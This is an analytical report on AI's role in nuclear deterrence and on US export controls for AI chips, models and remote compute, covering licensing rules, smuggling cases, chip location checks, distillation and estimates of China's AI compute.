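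Submarines are harder to find, because radar and visible light do not penetrate far into seawater. Navies listen for them instead, and AI could pick out faint engine noise in recordings from many underwater microphones. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, considers whether future AI could make the oceans "transparent". That would require sensors across vast areas and fast ways of collecting the data, because software can only detect sounds that the microphones pick up. Submarine builders can respond with quieter engines and decoys. A breakthrough in sensors would therefore worry them more than better software alone.

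On this evidence, AI will probably expose some mobile missiles, but it probably won't let an attacker be sure of destroying a rival's whole force. The threat is greater for China than for Russia or the United States because China has fewer nuclear weapons.

However, fear may be enough to cause dangerous changes. According to researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, China could have to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of its arsenal. Launching on warning would make a mistake like the one in 1983 far more dangerous. China has also built about 320 new missile silos, and worries about vulnerability could make it unwilling to accept limits on its arsenal, according to the Bulgarian report *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*.

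Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other which AI-related escalation risks they fear most. This would require little of either government and might correct exaggerated fears, such as that of a 90-second decision. It would help less with fears about the tracking of nuclear missiles, because the United States has reasons to find China's conventional missiles and the same satellites can find both kinds. A promise not to target the nuclear missiles would be hard to check.

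### What the governments have promised

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). A separate sentence called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary included the same point about human control.

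Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could use AI for warning, assessment and transmission without contradicting it. It does not specify how much time or independent information a leader must have, and it includes no way to check compliance. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI.

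It was still a change for China. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that two months earlier, at a summit on military AI, China had declined to sign a similar pledge that about 60 countries adopted. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the two governments then cooperated little on AI until Trump and Xi agreed to start talks in May 2026.

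War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that China's account of the September 2026 summit in Washington said more generally that "AI must be kept under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that advanced systems should not make independent decisions about major military operations. He gave no written text and did not define a major operation, according to Sky News Arabia.

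Russia has not publicly joined the understanding between Washington and Beijing. It has been more cautious than China about formal limits on AI in nuclear systems, according to South China Morning Post reporting relayed by Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA em armas*. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* reports that such limits could restrict Russia's freedom of action. These are press accounts, not official statements of Russian policy.

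Russia may have a particular reason for caution. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand, designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to the ChinaTalk discussion, Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Automation can also make a threat more believable, because it leaves leaders less able to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Leaders would gain this advantage by giving up the control that would let them stop after a false alarm.

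Before Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their negotiators discussed a joint commitment to human control. The declaration the leaders issued contains no such commitment, and none of its four points mentions AI (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). The fourth point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but sets no date or agenda. The omission of AI is unlikely to be due to translation, because the three governments published similar versions that differ mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026).

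No one has publicly explained why the commitment disappeared, and Russian caution is only one possibility. The promised dialogue could still cover AI. To make human control meaningful, governments would have to turn it from a principle into operational safeguards, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues. For example, they could agree not to base any launch decision on a single AI assessment, though a rival would find this very hard to verify.

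Some useful steps need not mention AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Under an agreement among all three, officers could check an unexpected warning from a satellite or an AI model against the list of notified launches.

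## How export controls on AI chips and models work

Restricting exports, unlike sharing launch notices, does not require a rival's cooperation. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for AI chips, issues licences and investigates breaches. It has changed the rules so often that exporters and BIS have disagreed about what was legal at a given time.

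### The exporter's decision

Whether a company needs a licence to ship AI chips abroad, and how likely BIS is to grant one, depends on how powerful the chips are, where they are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them.

The main measure of a chip's processing power is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some weaker chips that fit a lot of processing into a small area. Servers containing these chips need licences too.

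The tightest limits apply to Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Iran and North Korea among its members, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security also considers who the buyer's ultimate parent is. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's operations anywhere abroad.

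A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe how BIS has judged applications since 19 November 2026:

| Shipment of covered chips | Licence policy |
|---|---|
| Chips up to about the level of the H200, from the United States to China or Macau | Case by case, with conditions |
| Most other shipments to embargoed countries or companies based there | Presumption of denial |
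| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Case by case; no licence needed for American-owned recipients whose suppliers file monthly reports |
| The United Arab Emirates, and other countries on two wider watch lists | Presumption of approval |
| Any data centre abroad that gives companies from embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP | Case by case |

Suppose an exporter wants to send 1,000 H200s to a data centre in Malaysia. If an American company owns the data centre, the destination alone does not mean the exporter needs a licence. If the ultimate owner is Chinese, the exporter needs one and BIS will probably refuse. An American-owned data centre might still rent the chips to Chinese companies. The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or H200s, which each have a TPP of 15,800. The exporter therefore needs a licence if it knows the data centre will rent 800 of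 the chips to Chinese companies, but not if it will rent 700 to them.

An exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. It has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

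### From the first chip rules to the H200

BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. It wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The rules covered chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept almost all of their processing power.

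In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This makes it harder to evade the limit by replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS also extended the licence requirement to cover 43 countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023)). They included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS had seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted items through third countries (Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023)). The same revision introduced the requirement for Chinese companies operating abroad.

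The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It placed few limits on 18 favoured countries and capped the number of chips that many others could receive. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal or replace the rule for another 18 months. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, this delay left a gap in which data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore and rented computing power to Chinese companies.

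The US government was also changing its policy on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, half the main limit, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

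The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for much stronger chips. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres exceed both limits. The exporter must meet several conditions:

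- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that those customers need.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch before it leaves the country.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

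The cap on shipments to China depends on American demand. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The cap protects the American advantage in that chip but puts no fixed limit on how much compute China can buy.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China and for chips shipped from a third country, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of importing H200s into Beijing than into Kuala Lumpur. BIS may have wanted every licensed chip to pass through an American laboratory first. That would explain the presumption for chips shipped from third countries, but not for chips shipped directly from the United States to a Chinese company in Malaysia.

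Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Critics quoted by Reuters replied that the H200 would help China modernise its armed forces and reduce the American lead in AI. Officials weigh these aims case by case, so it is hard to tell from the rule how many chips China will get. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November. The number delivered may be lower.

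### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, usually by renting them. BIS used to say that export rules did not cover this service, because the data centre sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether that included renting chips to one. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly as a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

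The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated its announcement of a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), 15 November 2026 and put the text on public display the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was scheduled for publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies because it is an interim final rule.

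The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work or resources, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting 800 H100s between two linked sites. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company. It still applies after the chips arrive, so an operator that first serves local banks and later rents the same chips to Chinese companies may need a licence at that point.

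The limit is low for training a large model. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Those chips total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without crossing the limit at any of them. This would work well for inference, where each request needs only a few chips, but poorly for a single large training run, where the chips must exchange data constantly.

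The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets smuggling as well as rental. BIS describes the risk of diversion there as "higher-than-normal" and can add other countries to the list. The exemption for American-owned recipients applies only to these country-based licences, so an American data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the 12 million TPP limit. Each month, its supplier has to report the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity.

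Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. However, the chips used for recommendations could also train a language model, and an inspector could not tell from the hardware which they were doing. The exemption therefore depends on operators honestly reporting that they use the chips only for recommendations.

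Data centres that already provided large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. A&O Shearman notes that BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of compute that triggers the 90-day deadline, though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

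BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal under the 2023 rule, which it reads as covering chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, or for a data centre where such a company used more than half of the compute. It advises anyone who broke that rule to report it voluntarily. An operator that applies for a licence to continue could reveal what BIS regards as a past breach.

The claim is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It had also advised companies that computing services fell outside its rules, which is hard to explain if it already had those powers. BIS can argue that it is regulating the chips rather than the service, and that the chips remain under American jurisdiction after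 export. The administration was also divided, with BIS announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

### Chipmaking equipment and memory

A country that cannot buy AI chips may try to make them, so the controls also cover the machines and parts it would need. The 2022 rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips but not older ones. In 2023 BIS added more equipment, partly to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions. According to Holland & Knight (2024), a factory counts as advanced if, for example, it makes processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or smaller, or storage chips with at least 128 layers.

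Many chipmaking machines come from outside the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. In December 2024 it extended this authority to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-made chip, and told exporters to presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rule could affect virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, although only some types are restricted across China, and others are restricted only when they are going to particular listed factories.

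The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, without which a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The earlier controls had concentrated on the processor, so a Chinese company with its own processor design could still buy Korean memory for it. The 2026 limit on remote access does not count memory sold separately.

A Chinese company could also design an AI chip and hire a foreign factory to make it. To prevent this, the rules require factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have acceptable evidence that it is not. The November rule allows fewer kinds of evidence when the designer comes from China or another country on the licence lists. It also requires a licence for controlled chips if BIS has not approved or authorised their designer. Holland & Knight expects the rule, which is meant to stop Chinese front companies,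 to immediately disrupt some Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorized".

### Inspections, blacklists and prosecutions

BIS can check whether exported chips are where the exporter said they would be. In an end-use check, its officials visit the buyer and look for the chips, which generally requires the host government's permission. Since October 2022, BIS has automatically considered restricting a company if the host government prevents a check on it.

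The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. A listing usually stops legal shipments, but smugglers can set up a new company under another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until at least 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

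The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell chip smuggling from legal rental. Authorities have investigated for more than two years whether it illegally diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented compute in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Singaporean companies could buy the chips without a licence until November 2026, and most people in the industry thought that renting them out was legal. Having many Chinese customers was therefore not evidence of smuggling.

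Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In late November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, though the diversion remains an allegation. Earlier that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once ran Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

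The government can also bring criminal charges. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the California server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder. They allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Even large servers can be smuggled without being hidden if an intermediary company orders them, declares a legal destination and ships them on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, and he had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling.

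Foreign governments can help by collecting better records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two could expose a data centre that imported thousands of chips but used too little electricity to run them.

### Finding a chip by its response time

A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. A trusted server sends it an unpredictable number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

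maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but not in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Moving the chip further away or relaying its messages only makes the reply slower.

A slow reply is much less informative. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Singapore and Hong Kong. The chip could even be next door to the server, on a congested network. The true distance is usually well below the maximum because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but a slow reply to any of them does not prove that the chip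 has moved.

The calculation also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device near the server can respond in its place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond. A chip that a Malaysian data centre rents to a Chinese company passes the test, because the test checks only the chip's location.

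Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It has offered the software to customers as an option, which smugglers would presumably decline. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks and reports of diversion for advanced AI chips. Nvidia opposes such requirements, but the bill gained support after the Megaspeed scandal, and Reuters reported in late November that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill in December.

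### Controls on models and weights

Model weights are harder to control than chips because they are easy to copy. The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to require export licences for them. It covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but not open ones, since a licence cannot keep weights secret once a developer has published them. The administration never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule repealed it along with the rest of the framework.

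Controlling access to a model is different from controlling its weights. A customer who uses a closed model through its developer's service, like one who rents chips, benefits from the technology without possessing it. The developer can also cut off a customer at any time.

The US government used that ability in June 2026, when it made Anthropic briefly suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable and Mythos models. BIS was not enforcing the control on weights at the time, so the lack of an enforced rule did not guarantee foreign customers access. A suspension can stop a foreign intelligence agency from using a model to find software flaws if the developer can identify the agency. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had posed as legitimate security companies. A suspension based on nationality also cuts off allies and ordinary businesses. Customers who fear another suspension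 have a reason to choose open models, including Chinese ones, because they can keep running them on their own servers even if the US government orders one.

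## What the export controls have achieved

The export controls have helped leave China with far less compute than the United States. Whether that is a success depends on the controls' purpose, and Washington has had more than one. BIS presented the first rules in 2022 as a way to limit Chinese weapons and repression. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about advanced AI, which would make an American lead the goal. Some supporters hope to slow the development of dangerous systems, and others want to use the controls in negotiations. These aims can conflict, because a government cannot permanently deny China chips and also offer them as a concession. In January 2026 Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress considered restricting cloud access, a combination that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes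 as "mixed signals".

### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The measure ignores memory and software, and therefore undervalues a chip like the H20. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave this breakdown:

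| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because it comes mostly from company filings. To estimate rented capacity, the analyst gave each known or suspected overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered ones and ran a simulation that drew values at random. None of the four major American cloud companies would tell him what share of their compute served Chinese customers.

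A colleague at ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. He assumed that about 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 per cent would give 5.6 million and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million, so the two estimates may agree by chance.

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggling 22 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The remote-access figure is rented capacity as a share of all the compute Chinese companies use, at home or abroad. The Russian outlet ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts that capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of just over 4 million. These press accounts give no margin of error, and the estimate has the same problem as ChinaTalk's,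 because few cloud companies disclose their customers.

In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered its estimate of the rented share to about a fifth. But it estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train frontier models, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips.

Smuggling is just as hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the quantity each might sell. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether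 investigators find a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

### Approved and delivered chips

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. If all of them had arrived, and each is counted as one H100-equivalent, they would have raised ChinaTalk's April total by roughly a third.

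Hardly any of the 879,000 AI chips that the US approved for sale to China arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received one, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the licensing data still list several large orders as "not shipped". Exporters do not fully use many of their licences, as BIS noted when Congress released an earlier set of figures in 2023 (The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The 879,000 figure therefore shows how much the administration was willing to let companies sell, which is far more than the compute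 China gained.

Beijing is responsible for much of the difference. It has effectively blocked H200 imports to make companies use Chinese chips, although a large stock is reportedly waiting in Hong Kong (Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). Chinese companies found a partial substitute in Nvidia's gaming and design cards, which fall just below the American limits. 80,000 Hours reports that they bought more than a million for AI in 2026.

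Washington did hold back another large order. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for about 1.1 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China rents abroad.

### What holds Huawei back

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, a Chinese foundry, to make their processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia will produce.

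High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's estimate of the memory in this year's chips shows how little of it China can make:

| Ascend chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese-made |
| 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from a Samsung stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

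Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The second constraint is the processor. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference by putting more silicon in each package and connecting hundreds of chips in one system, but larger packages are more likely to contain a fault. Huawei's newest chip is still about half as fast as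 the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Other American estimates are even lower. Citing the Institute for Progress, Feith told Congress that Huawei would probably produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, even if it made 4 million chips that year. Huawei can increase production and still fall further behind because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

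### What DeepSeek shows

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said that training had cost only $6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them.

The DeepSeek episode showed that the first rules still allowed the sale of very good chips, and that a skilled team could do a great deal with about 2,000 of them. This is not evidence that compute has stopped mattering, because the cost of one training run leaves out failed experiments and the chips needed to serve customers. DeepSeek's techniques could also help American companies, which have more chips to run them on.

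Later Chinese models may depend on American hardware too. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If DePue is right, these models are evidence of gaps in the controls, and we can learn little from them about what China could do without American chips.

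Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that widespread use of China's open models also helps, because it leads to further improvements and keeps Chinese companies close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

### Distillation

A company distils a stronger model by asking it millions of questions and recording the answers and any reasoning the company can extract. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

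The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month lead that America's roughly 16-fold compute advantage should produce. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. Closing half of the lead would then be equivalent to two doublings of compute, or having four times as many chips.

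In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the two accusers' records. Even a confirmed case would not show how much of a model's ability came from copying.

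Distillation does not replace compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it mainly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. A company still needs a large cluster for pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, and more chips to serve users. Blocking distillation also would not stop Chinese companies from learning by other means. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less compute.

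### Delay or self-reliance

The best argument for the controls is that their effects are delayed. Chinese companies bought H800s while they could, stockpiled memory and then rented chips in Malaysia. Each of these sources kept Chinese models competitive for a time, and most are now running out or facing new restrictions. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) had already found that limited compute forced Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions.

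Enforcement also seems to work when governments try it. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

Chinese executives are now forecasting delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's next model is already late, but it was due in November, the month the remote-access rule took effect, so the rule probably does not explain the whole delay.

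ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half of it would mean a delay of five or six months. Chinese AI models would probably be delayed less, because Chinese companies can copy American progress. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how BIS applies the exemption for recommender systems. The operator of the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, which uses such systems and also trains frontier models.

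The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to use domestic chips, which were inferior and had immature software. Since then Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes, and Nvidia has lost its Chinese market. The November rule will push Alibaba to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China will accept slower chips and higher electricity use to control its own supply. On this view, Washington is permanently losing its influence over Chinese AI in exchange for a few years' advantage.

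But Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and then of the H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, so selling more chips might not have slowed its efforts much. The two arguments are also compatible, because Chinese companies could buy a growing share of their chips at home while the country's total compute fell further behind.

The case that the controls work with a delay would be much weaker if a Chinese company trained a model as good as the best American ones entirely on Chinese chips, or if the gap between the two countries' models had not widened a year or two after an effective crackdown on rented and smuggled chips. The self-reliance argument would look wrong if Chinese factories had guaranteed customers for several more years and still could not make good memory and processors in large numbers. It would also be weaker if Chinese companies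 went back to Nvidia as soon as both governments let them.

For now, the evidence favours the argument that the controls have slowed China's AI progress. Huawei's production remains small, and Chinese models still trail US models by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. However, nobody can observe how far they would trail without the controls.

### Whether the controls reach military users

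The export controls were originally meant to limit China's armed forces, but there is less public evidence on whether they have achieved this than on their other aims. The rules restrict civilian companies partly because they might share chips or models with the military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links, yet together they received about 31 per cent of the approvals for H200-class chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called this "astonishing". Being on the list does not show that a company would use a particular chip for military work. Tencent, for instance, needs many chips for its games and messaging service.

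C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought restricted American-designed hardware between July 2025 and January 2026. One contract, for a medical AI platform at Peking University's health science centre, included Nvidia networking equipment. C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. The contract shows that restricted equipment reaches Chinese institutions, but it does not show that the army benefited.

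Many military uses need few chips. An intelligence unit can download an open model and run it on a few servers. Even the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 140 times the compute in the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3. The controls are more likely to hinder projects that need huge amounts of compute, such as analysing surveillance data from a whole country. They may also delay the civilian models that the armed forces adopt. No public study measures either effect.

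### Whether the controls slow dangerous development

A chip that cannot go to China usually goes to someone else. American companies are short of compute, and they may take over data-centre capacity in Malaysia that Chinese companies have to give up. The controls therefore redistribute compute more than they reduce it, and the companies closest to building dangerous systems may end up with more of it.

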